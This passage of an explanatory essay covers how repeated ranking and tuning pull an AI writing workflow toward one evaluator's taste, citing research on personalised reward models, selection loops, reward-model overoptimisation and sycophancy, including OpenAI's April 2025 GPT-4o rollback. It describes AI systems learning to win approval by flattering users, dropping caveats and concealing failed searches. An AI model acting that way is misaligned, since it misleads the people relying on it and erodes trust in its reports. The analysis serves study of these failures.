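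In both studies the annotators wrote the text, so a model could learn their phrasing directly, whereas the analyst only judges text that the workflow wrote. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to her situation, because its annotators labelled existing texts. The researchers gave language models a learned representation of each annotator and their labelling habits. This improved performance by 4% to 17% on four datasets with more than 50 annotators each. With one of the models, accuracy at predicting which of two texts an annotator would find funnier rose from 54.3% to 58.2%. For hate speech, the best version of the method raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 76.7%. People differ in stable ways that a model can learn, and they seem to differ more about humour than about hate speech. However, part of the gain may come from how people use the labels, since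 someone who often answers "tie" is easier to predict once the model knows that.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this on rankings of model outputs in the InstructGPT project. They hired a second group of labelers who supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. The second group came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test, so the result is somewhat more reassuring than if both groups had passed it.

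It's still a weak test for taste. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When the gap in quality is that wide, evaluators with quite different tastes would pick the same winner. The reward models were about three points less accurate on labelers they hadn't been trained on, which is more sensitive evidence and also suggests a small pull. But those models learned from dozens of people, whose individual tastes largely cancel out, so the result can't show how far a model would have moved toward any one of them.

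The labelers' agreement with each other is more useful for estimating how much of a ranking reflects quality. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons and its held-out labelers on 77.3%. In the normal model, two evaluators whose scores correlate at r agree on 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of pairs, so these rates correspond to correlations of about 0.65 and 0.76. By that estimate, roughly two thirds of a single labeler's ranking reflects quality, and the rest reflects taste and noise.

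### How many comparisons capture one person?

Researchers deliberately train personalised reward models to learn each user's taste, so that the model scores the same output differently for different users. Their results show how quickly a system could pick up the analyst's taste.

Barreto and colleagues first train a model on many raters to find a set of features along which preferences vary. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and learn only that person's weight on each, which takes far less data. With 10 ranked examples, the model predicted about 70% of the user's other choices, and 30 examples were enough for it to adapt well. The general-purpose models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the same 10 examples in the prompt.

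The analyst's spreadsheet gains thirty comparisons in less than two weeks, even without counting overlapping pairs. But the raters in this experiment were simulated, and each applied its likes and dislikes for 13 measurable features, such as length or the number of adverbs, with perfect consistency. The method also needed other raters' data to find the features, and the analyst's colleague has no such data.

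Real people's individual preferences have been harder to learn. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) split each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal part. It used two collections of real preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, including 200 users from the second with a median of 225 comparisons each. Deleting all the personal parts changed accuracy on unseen comparisons by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A personal part fitted for 60 new users from 5 to 50 comparisons never did better than treating the new user like everyone else. With 5 comparisons it did 1.2 points worse, because it fitted noise.

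The researchers checked that their method could find personal preferences when these existed. For artificial users with strongly conflicting tastes, each user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single set for everyone predicted 52%. They also planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data and recovered them. They caution that weaker preferences, or ones their representation of the text doesn't capture, could still be there. The common part predicted only about 67% of choices on Community Alignment, and the choices it missed could reflect taste, noise or both.

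Eldagla and colleagues also found an error that had made an earlier method look much better than it was. *LoRe* (2025) likewise learns shared features and a few personal weights. Its published code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could pick the winner from the punctuation. Correcting the error lowered accuracy on unseen comparisons from about 98% to about 59%. A colleague who exports the analyst's spreadsheet for training could make a similar mistake, and a very high score on held-back rankings would be a reason to look for one.

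Much of the contrast between simulated and real users comes from how much they disagree with one another. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of modelling preferences on two synthetic datasets and one real one, in which the five most active annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. At least one of the five dissented on 49% of pairs, yet the majority's choice matched each individual's 81% to 87% of the time. Personalising the reward model gained little on this real dataset, but when synthetic users disagreed strongly, the choice of method made a difference of up to 36%.

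The annotators agreed less closely than the figure of 81% to 87% suggests. Each annotator's own vote presumably counted toward the majority, in which case five people tossing coins would each match it 69% of the time. The annotators clearly shared standards, but there was still some individual variation for a system to learn.

Dong and colleagues also took a reward model that had already learned general standards of safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Training on the real annotators' preferences hardly changed its scores on a general benchmark. Training on the preferences of synthetic users, who disagreed much more, made it better at predicting their choices but lowered its safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%. In that case the model moved toward the user and away from standards that most evaluators share, which is worse than learning the user's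 taste with no loss of quality.

Agreement between raters varies widely from task to task. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between nine people who rated language models' responses. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI-written advice for managers, and the average correlation between pairs of experts was only 0.158. The second task looks more like the briefings. But the experts gave nearly everything a high score, so the advice may have varied too little in quality for them to agree on an order, as in the last row of the table. The low correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they had strong and conflicting tastes.

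Personalised answers fall somewhere in between. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, trained annotators agreed only moderately about them, and reward models trained on the ratings reached a rank correlation of about 0.3 with people. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) isolates taste more directly by pairing two responses of high general quality, one that follows a particular user's written criteria and one that violates them. Human evaluators confirmed that personal preference was the main difference between the two. The benchmark could separate taste from quality because it had the written criteria and a second opinion on quality, both of which are missing from the analyst's column of ranks.

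### Feedback tuned on teaching assistants' choices

*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, 2025) describes a system that resembles the analyst's loop. In a university probability course, teaching assistants graded homework with two AI-written comments beside each answer. They could send one, edit it or write their own. After each assignment, the researchers used these choices to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with direct preference optimisation. The new version then wrote comments for the next assignment. Each round supplied an average of 1,408 preference pairs.

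In the main test, ten evaluators compared comments from the tuned model and GPT-4o blind. They preferred the tuned model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%, and found neither acceptable in the remaining 3%. They also rated the tuned model's comments as more insightful (3.13 vs. 2.79 on a five-point scale). The tuned model had been through several rounds, so these results don't isolate the effect of the first round.

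The only evidence of the first round's effect is which comments the teaching assistants chose while grading. Before any preference tuning, the Llama model had been trained on feedback from earlier terms, and assistants used its comments for 12.5% of answers and GPT-4o's for 16.3%. After one round of preference tuning, they used Llama's for 29.7% and GPT-4o's for 21.1%. That shift is large, but the assignment had also changed, and only one assistant graded each problem, so one person's habits could explain part of it. On the next assignment, which had a new class and a different teaching team, Llama's lead shrank to 16.3% against 14.8%.

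All ten people who judged the comments were current or former course staff, and they were asked to choose according to their own teaching preferences. GPT-4o, used as an automatic critic, was the closest thing to an outside judge. It scored the tuned comments higher on correctness (0.93 against 0.86) but lower on suggesting improvements (0.16 against 0.23). The teachers' own comments scored 0.32 on suggestions, so by this measure tuning on teachers' choices did not produce feedback like theirs. The study did not measure whether students learned more.

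The project was meant to move the system somewhat toward the staff, because comments should use the course's terminology and match how its staff explain things. The higher correctness score suggests that quality improved too. But judges from the same staff would reward both shared quality and local taste, so we can't tell how much each contributed to their 56.8%.

### How large is the first pull?

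Agreement between evaluators limits how far a single round can pull the system toward the ranker's taste. If two evaluators with unrelated tastes have scores that correlate at r, quality accounts for a share r of the variance, and taste for at most 1 − r. Selecting the top draft then gains at most (1 − r) / r units of taste for each unit of quality. This limit is about 0.03 for the nine raters who nearly always agreed, about 0.5 for the InstructGPT labelers, and more than 5 for the experts on managerial advice. The true figures are lower because some of the disagreement is noise. The calculation also counts anything the evaluators share as quality, including any habits they picked up from the same instructions.

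The worked example's ratio of half a unit of taste per unit of quality is a plausible guess for the briefings, but none of these studies measured that ratio for one person tuning one workflow. If the first week's drafts vary a lot and some contain plain errors, the analyst's ranking will mostly remove bad drafts, and the committee will probably like the second week's briefings better too. If the workflow already writes competent drafts that differ mainly in length and tone, the first round will mostly teach it which length and tone she likes.

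## What happens when the ranking and tuning are repeated?

If one round moves the briefings a little toward the analyst's taste, ten rounds could move them much further or leave them about where the first round did, depending mostly on whether each round builds on the previous round's outputs. Her preferences may also change as she reads, which *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) includes in its model, but the shift can be large even if they stay fixed.

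### How a mild preference compounds

Suppose a share p of this week's drafts are in style A and the rest in style B. The workflow pairs the drafts at random, the analyst picks a winner from each pair, and next week's drafts have the same proportions of A and B as the winners. When she compares an A with a B, she picks A with probability q.

A random pair contains two A drafts with probability p², and then the winner is certainly an A. It contains one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the winner is an A with probability q. The new share of A is therefore

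p' = p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p).

Starting from an even split, this gives:

| Chance that A beats B | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 51% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With q = 0.6, the analyst picks B four times out of ten, but the workflow still reaches 60% A after two rounds and keeps moving toward A. This happens because she compares individual drafts rather than judging the mix of styles, and A has the advantage in those comparisons however common it already is. Her choices could eliminate style B even if she wanted a few style B briefings each week.

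Good qualities spread in the same way. Suppose that half of the drafts cite the original report instead of a press release, and that these beat the others 80% of the time. If we treat this trait and style A separately, the first round raises the share of well-sourced drafts by 15 percentage points and the share of style A by 5. By the sixth round, nearly all the drafts are well sourced, so their share rises by only 1.3 points, while style A's rises by 3.9. The tuning therefore shifts from mostly improving the briefings to mostly adjusting them to her taste, even though she ranks them the same way in every round.

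The formula gives the average result, and a small workflow can differ a lot from it. Twenty drafts make ten pairs and ten winners. In the first round, the expected share of A among the winners is 55%, but with only ten winners the standard deviation is about 16 points, three times the expected shift toward A. If the colleague copies only the top three drafts into the prompt, luck matters even more. One style could disappear within a few weeks even if the analyst had no preference between them, and it might not come back if the model mostly imitates its examples. So a workflow that has become uniform hasn't necessarily moved toward her taste.

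### Retraining on the winners

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a general version of this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which show a user four pictures and enlarge the one the user picks. The enlarged pictures end up in datasets that can train later models. In their mathematical model, the generator produces K outputs, a person picks one with Bradley-Terry probabilities (extended to more than two options), and the next generator learns to reproduce the picks. With K = 2 and two styles, their equation reduces to the update above.

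The average of exp(score) provably rises every round until it reaches the highest value that the starting model could produce. The guaranteed rise in each round is proportional to the variance of exp(score) across the outputs, so it shrinks as the outputs' scores become more alike. In the limit, only the highest-scoring outputs remain, in the same proportions to each other as at the start. If the analyst likes all style A drafts equally and prefers them to style B drafts, the workflow keeps its full variety of A drafts and eventually stops producing B drafts.

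When a person repeatedly picks favourites and the generator learns to imitate them, the loop ends up maximising the picker's score, even though nobody fits a reward model or tells the generator what to maximise. An analyst who thinks she is just saving good examples is therefore optimising the workflow for her own preferences.

The speed depends on how many options she picks from. With K options, an output's probability can't grow by more than a factor of K in one round, so picking from pairs can at most double it. As K becomes very large, one round multiplies each output's probability by exp(score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After t rounds, the factor is exp(t × score), which gives the optimum of KL-penalised training with β = 1/t, as Ferbach and colleagues point out. With the earlier gap of 1.39 between the styles, four such rounds would produce odds of 256 to 1 in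 favour of A, the same as a single training run with β = 0.25.

The same reasoning applies to a KL penalty that is reset each round. If every round uses the previous round's tuned model as its starting model, the penalty applies only to the latest step. Each step then looks cautious, but the overall penalty is weak, and ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. The penalty does not weaken in this way if every round measures distance from the original model.

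These results assume that the generator can learn any distribution perfectly and that the person's scores never change. Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as planes and cats. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and retrained on the 2,500 that a simulated person picked. When this person favoured planes, the outputs collapsed toward planes over ten rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same shift toward planes, although deliberately misleading picks disrupted it.

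Another of their experiments is closer to the analyst's situation. The simulated person had no favourite class and preferred pictures that an image classifier could identify with confidence. The mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Similarly, if the analyst rewards clear briefings and some subjects are easier to write about clearly, winning examples will come disproportionately from those subjects. The workflow could then get worse at the difficult subjects, even though she never preferred the easy ones.

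Mixing in reference data, meaning examples from outside the loop, changes where the process ends. Let half of each round's examples come from a fixed set split evenly between A and B, and let the other half be the analyst's picks. With q = 0.6, the update becomes

p' = 0.25 + 0.5 × (p + 0.2p(1 − p)).

Setting p' = p gives p² + 4p − 2.5 = 0, so p = √6.5 − 2 ≈ 0.55. The share of A settles near 55% instead of rising toward 100%. If only a tenth of the examples are reference data, the share settles near 79%.

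Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop with enough reference data stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference distribution and still scores higher than that distribution. When the person picks from pairs, this bound holds if the picks make up less than half of the data. The half-and-half example falls just outside the theorem, but the equation can be solved directly. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a mix of two thirds real pictures and one third picks kept the ten classes roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off. How well this remedy works in practice depends on where the reference examples come from.

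### Which workflows compound

The selection update approximately describes workflows that feed winners back as examples or training data. In the briefing workflow, this happens when the colleague pastes last week's best drafts into the prompt, or trains the model further on them, and the next batch imitates them. A model shown seven A examples and three B examples won't necessarily write 70% A. It may copy the majority style nearly every time, which would make the workflow converge faster than the table shows.

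Drift does not build up from round to round in a workflow that refits its rubric from scratch. Suppose the drafting prompt and model stay fixed, and each week the colleague writes new instructions for an LLM judge based on the analyst's rankings. The judge then picks one draft from each pair. If half of all drafts are in style A and the judge picks A over B 60% of the time, 55% of the forwarded briefings will be in style A in both the first week and the tenth. The judge may come to match the analyst's preferences more closely, but it still chooses from the same mix of drafts.

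Many prompt edits fall between these cases. In the first week, the colleague adds an instruction to be brief. The drafts get shorter, but the analyst still tends to prefer the shorter ones, so the colleague adds "cut background that the reader already knows". The second instruction doesn't replace the first, so their effects accumulate. If the colleague instead deleted the old instructions each week and wrote new ones based on the original drafts and all the rankings so far, he would be refitting from scratch.

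In the two-style model, the workflow can only change how often it writes A and B, but a language model can also write briefings shorter than any it has written before. Suppose draft lengths are normally distributed, with an average of 600 words and a standard deviation of 100, and the analyst picks the shorter of two drafts 60% of the time. The winners will average about 11 words shorter than the full batch. If each round's drafts centre on the average of the previous round's winners and vary as much as before, drafts will average about 113 words shorter after ten rounds and 226 after twenty.

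Whether the drafts stop getting shorter depends on what she prefers. If she picks whichever draft is closer to 450 words, the average length will move toward 450 and stay there. That is useful if she is the only reader. But if she is skimming and tends to choose whichever draft takes less effort, the drafts will keep shrinking until something important is obviously missing. One week of rankings isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because when the drafts average 600 words, she would tend to pick the shorter one in both.

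### When the learned score goes wrong

So far, the analyst has judged every pair herself. If an LLM judge or reward model replaces her, repeated tuning can also amplify errors in its scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in OpenAI's InstructGPT setting. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels. When they optimised outputs against the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell.

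They describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the gold score follows

gold score = d × (a − b × d),

and for reinforcement learning it follows

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d).

The initial benefit of optimisation is a, and b determines how quickly the learned score becomes misleading. Both depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers found this formula using up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

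Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root, so d is 0.80 for the best of 4 drafts and 2.43 for the best of 1,000. If, for example, a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score is 0.67 with 4 drafts, 1.25 with 1,000 and 1.16 with 60,000. A workflow that writes only a few drafts would be far from the peak. With a less reliable judge, say b = 0.6, the gold score peaks at 4 or 5 drafts, and about two fifths of the improvement is lost by 16 drafts.

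Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes. Random error in the learned score reduces the improvement, as noise did in the one-round example, but if the error is independent and normally distributed, it never makes the true score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a judge may learn from drafts of 400 to 700 words that shorter ones tend to win. That rule is reasonable within that range, but optimisation takes the drafts outside it, and the judge may then give its highest score to a draft of 60 words.

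In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the learned score at a given distance from the starting model, but not the gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Tuning directly on preferences has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted those results well. Correcting for length, a feature that such methods often exploit, didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

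More rankings help, but only once there are enough of them. Gao and colleagues' reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The analyst would need more than ten weeks to produce that many, even counting her overlapping pairs as separate comparisons. An LLM judge starts with far more knowledge about good writing than those models had, so it can learn something from 30 examples. But where it gets her preferences wrong, a week's rankings may contain too little evidence to correct it.

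Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how far additional rankings extend the useful range. They find that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL divergence the tuning is allowed to use, whichever is smaller. They derived this formula from a simplified mathematical model and tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons from a simulated evaluator with 70 billion parameters. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

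Taken at face value, this means that going from one week of the analyst's pairs (190) to twenty weeks (3,800) would raise the achievable improvement by only about 25%, because the square root of the logarithm grows slowly. The calculation is rough, since her pairs overlap and the formula works best for large numbers. The theory also assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of their quality, but in a repeated loop each week's pairs come from drafts that earlier rankings have already shaped.

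### What fresh rankings correct

Collecting new rankings on the latest outputs should help with errors outside the original range. Once the workflow produces 60-word drafts, the analyst can rank them last, and the next version of the judge can learn from that. Gao and colleagues calculate the potential benefit but do not test it. They split a total distance d into k equal rounds, fit a new reward model in each, and assume that a and b stay the same. Each round then contributes (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)), and the total is

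d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k).

The last term, the gain from working in rounds, grows with the logarithm of k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight. Repetition does not change a, which includes the effort wasted on random error.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such a loop for four rounds, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters to simulate the evaluator. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated evaluator picked one from each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these picks and tuned the language model against it. They then used the tuned language model to write the next round's responses. They ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight different random seeds.

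After one round, strong tuning made the outputs worse than the starting model's by the simulated evaluator's standards. With repeated rounds, the learned score moved closer to the evaluator's. When the researchers restarted tuning from the original model each round, the outputs stayed better than that model's even under strong tuning. For most methods, the gains shrank after about three rounds. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method the researchers tried.

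Pooling the ranking data from all rounds gave the best results of the three methods compared. Using only the latest round's data gave the worst, and using a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds did slightly better. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as either alternative, so its advantage probably came mostly from its size and partly from its variety of old and new outputs.

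The analyst's older rankings also preserve comparisons that the workflow no longer produces. If 10 of her 20 drafts are in style A and 10 are in style B, the ranking contains 100 comparisons between the styles. With 18 A drafts and 2 B drafts, it contains 36, and with 20 A drafts, it contains none. A judge fitted only to the ranking from a week with 20 A drafts would have no evidence about when she prefers B.

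Wolf and colleagues also varied which model each round of tuning started from. Returning to the original model each time was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the latest tuned model, early mistakes were hard to undo. After overoptimisation in the second round, the average gold score did not get back above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward models had improved. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's outputs, which left later tuning with few alternatives to learn from. For prompts, the equivalent of returning to the original model is rewriting the original prompt using all the rankings, instead of adding another correction to the latest version. The experiment did not include prompts, though, and deleting a bad instruction is much easier than reversing training.

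In these experiments, the simulated evaluator's score is correct by definition and is the only measure of quality. When the learned score gets closer to it, the outputs improve by that measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out mismatches between the verdicts people record and what they actually want.

The analyst's scores reflect her taste as well as quality, so she can be wrong about which draft is better. Even if enough fresh rankings made the judge score each draft exactly as she would on average, selecting drafts with it would still add one unit of taste for every two of quality, as in the one-round example without noise. Further rounds would bring the workflow closer to her scores without changing that ratio.

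New rankings from the same analyst can therefore correct the judge's errors about what she prefers, but not errors that come from her own preferences or reading habits. If the judge rewards drafts that open with an irrelevant number, she will notice and correct it by ranking those drafts lower. If she likes drafts without caveats, she will rank them highly every week, and each round will give the judge more evidence that caveats are unwanted. If she skims the later drafts, she will keep ranking those with confident openings highly unless she starts reading further.

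The loop would settle if it reached what Wolf and colleagues call a "performatively stable" reward model, one that would stay the same if researchers optimised outputs against it, collected new verdicts on those outputs and fitted it again. They note that repeated tuning isn't guaranteed to approach such a state quickly, because a small change in the score can cause a large change in the outputs. If the briefing workflow did reach it, the judge would be able to predict the analyst's choices among the current drafts, but a committee that needs the missing caveats could be just as badly served as before.

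### Agents that adapt to an LLM evaluator

The closest measurements of repeated adaptation through prompts, rather than model training, come from *EPC* (2026), an anonymous paper that has not completed peer review. It describes a standard procedure for measuring how an evaluator's preferences carry over from one kind of task to another and collects results from five earlier studies. All the evaluators are language models, so the results are at best indirect evidence about a person's rankings.

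In this procedure, an agent has 11 prompt strategies, each with a weight that determines how often the agent uses it. In each of 30 rounds, the agent draws a strategy and writes one response with it and another with a fixed "step by step" strategy. An LLM evaluator picks the better response. The drawn strategy's weight rises by 0.08 if its response wins and falls by 0.04 if it loses. The agent then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

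The main measure, γ, compares the final weights of two agents. One trained only on image-related tasks, and the other trained on text tasks first and image-related tasks afterwards. γ is the distance between the two weight vectors divided by the length of the image-only agent's vector. A value of 0 means that the earlier text training had no effect on the final weights. If each agent ends up using a single strategy, and the two strategies differ, γ is about 1.41.

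| Evaluator | Repetitions | Average γ | Repetitions with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.18 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 1.15 | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 8 | 1.06 | 0% |
| qwen-plus | 30 | 0.19 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-chat, judging its own outputs | 30 | 0.03 | 97% |

The first three rows suggest that what an agent learns in early rounds can persist after the task changes. If the briefing workflow behaved similarly, habits it picked up while the analyst ranked budget briefings could carry over to foreign policy briefings. But γ measures carry-over between tasks, not how close the agent has come to the evaluator's taste. It also doesn't subtract the differences that would arise by chance between two agents with identical training.

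The update rule may account for part of the result. A win adds twice as much weight as a loss removes, so even after rescaling, trying a strategy increases its weight on average if it wins just over a third of the time. A strategy that usually loses can therefore become more common because the agent keeps drawing it. *EPC* acknowledges that the unequal steps may inflate γ. With equal steps and GPT-4o as the evaluator, γ was zero in all 8 repetitions, but the evaluator may have changed versions around the same time, so the cause is unclear.

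The numbers are also unstable. Later tests with GPT-4o, through a different provider and with five repetitions each, gave 0.80 and 0.72. The paper says that measurements can reverse within four weeks, but the two results it cites for this come from different models, GPT-4o and qwen-plus. Its low values don't necessarily mean that an evaluator has little influence, because an evaluator that can't tell good responses from bad would also produce them. In the reference version, the evaluator sees only the first 300 characters of each response, so an agent that adapts to it is adapting to judgments of the opening sentences.

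### When several workflows share their winners

In a single loop, more curation moves the outputs closer to the curator's preferences, but it can do the opposite when workflows learn from each other. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image models on real pictures and pictures that either model had generated. One model's simulated curator preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. When no more than 30% of the generated pictures used to train the first model came from the second, raising the share of curated data in the first model's training from 50% to 60% made its pictures suit its own curator better. When more came from the second model, the same increase made them suit that curator less. The extra curated data then included more pictures selected for the opposite taste.

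Something similar could happen if the analyst and her colleague each ran a briefing workflow that took examples from a shared folder of winning drafts. Saving more winners could then move the analyst's briefings away from her preferences, because many of the new examples would be drafts her colleague liked for their caveats.

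## Does the system learn to win approval instead of doing the task well?

The system can learn to do the task well and to win approval at the same time. The analyst's rankings reward whatever looks good to her in the time she has, and most of what looks good is good. But extra length, a confident tone, tidy formatting and agreement with the reader can also win approval without improving a briefing, and tuning reinforces them too. The size of this effect depends on how much she checks and how strongly the system is tuned to her rankings.

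### Why dropped caveats win

If the analyst ranks her 20 drafts in an hour, she has three minutes for each. She can tell whether a draft is clear, but she doesn't have time to open its sources, so she can easily miss a dropped caveat, such as the one about the single quarter's data.

Let d be the probability that she notices such an omission, and suppose she always ranks the draft lower when she does. When she doesn't notice, she prefers the shorter draft with probability s. The draft without the caveat then beats one that keeps it with probability

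q = (1 − d) × s.

This is above one half whenever d is less than 1 − 1/(2s). If s = 0.8, she has to catch more than 37.5% of omissions to stop them from spreading. If she catches only 25%, q is 0.6, and the selection loop described earlier raises the share of drafts that omit caveats from 50% to 89% in ten rounds, even though she penalises every omission she sees.

Ranking several drafts of the same briefing side by side helps at first, because a draft that keeps the caveat shows her what the others lack. If she still picks a shorter one, her choice reflects her taste or her judgement that the caveat is minor. Once all the drafts omit the caveat, comparing them no longer reveals that it is missing.

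She also can't see some of the workflow's steps. If the archive search fails, a draft that reports the failure looks unfinished beside one that fills the gap with general background. She ranks the honest draft lower, so tuning makes the workflow less likely to mention failed searches.

A draft can also rank highly because it agrees with the person ranking it. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it more broadly, to include responses that exploit evaluators' quirks to look preferable instead of improving. If the analyst has argued for months that the government will cut a subsidy, she may find a draft that reaches the same conclusion well judged and examine its evidence less closely. If she then spent an hour checking the sources, she might lower her ranking of that draft, though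 she would still prefer short drafts.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a system becoming too agreeable after a change in training is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

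OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is more specific. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

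The company's "early assessment" was that each change, not just the thumbs data, may have contributed to the problem. It said that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable responses, was "likely amplifying" the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data mattered.

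OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a few users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

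The analyst would repeat this mistake if she tested the tuned workflow by checking whether she ranks its drafts above the old ones, because a workflow that had learned to win her approval would pass that test.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

The most direct evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One dataset consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's voters had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The news site The Decoder quotes an example in which someone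 had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. One also varied how warm and human-like the reply sounded, and the other also varied whether participants believed it came from an AI or a person. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives in an eight-turn chat with an affirming or a disapproving model.

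The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after affirming replies, on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Would return | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
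| Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Participants rated the affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality, although these replies left them more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. A warmer tone did not significantly change either effect. Participants often described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair", so an analyst could easily mistake agreement for good analysis.

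We can roughly convert the live-chat result into a win rate. The width of the confidence interval implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings were roughly normal, a random participant who used the affirming model would give a higher rating than a random participant who used the disapproving one about 59% of the time. That is almost the 60% win rate at which caveats mostly disappeared in ten rounds. But each participant saw only one of the two models, and someone who saw both side by side might notice the flattery.

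The study compared affirming replies with disapproving ones. It had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings. They showed that approval would reward sycophancy, and they argue that this has probably already shifted models' behaviour, but their experiments did not test whether it has.

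### What reward models and LLM judges add

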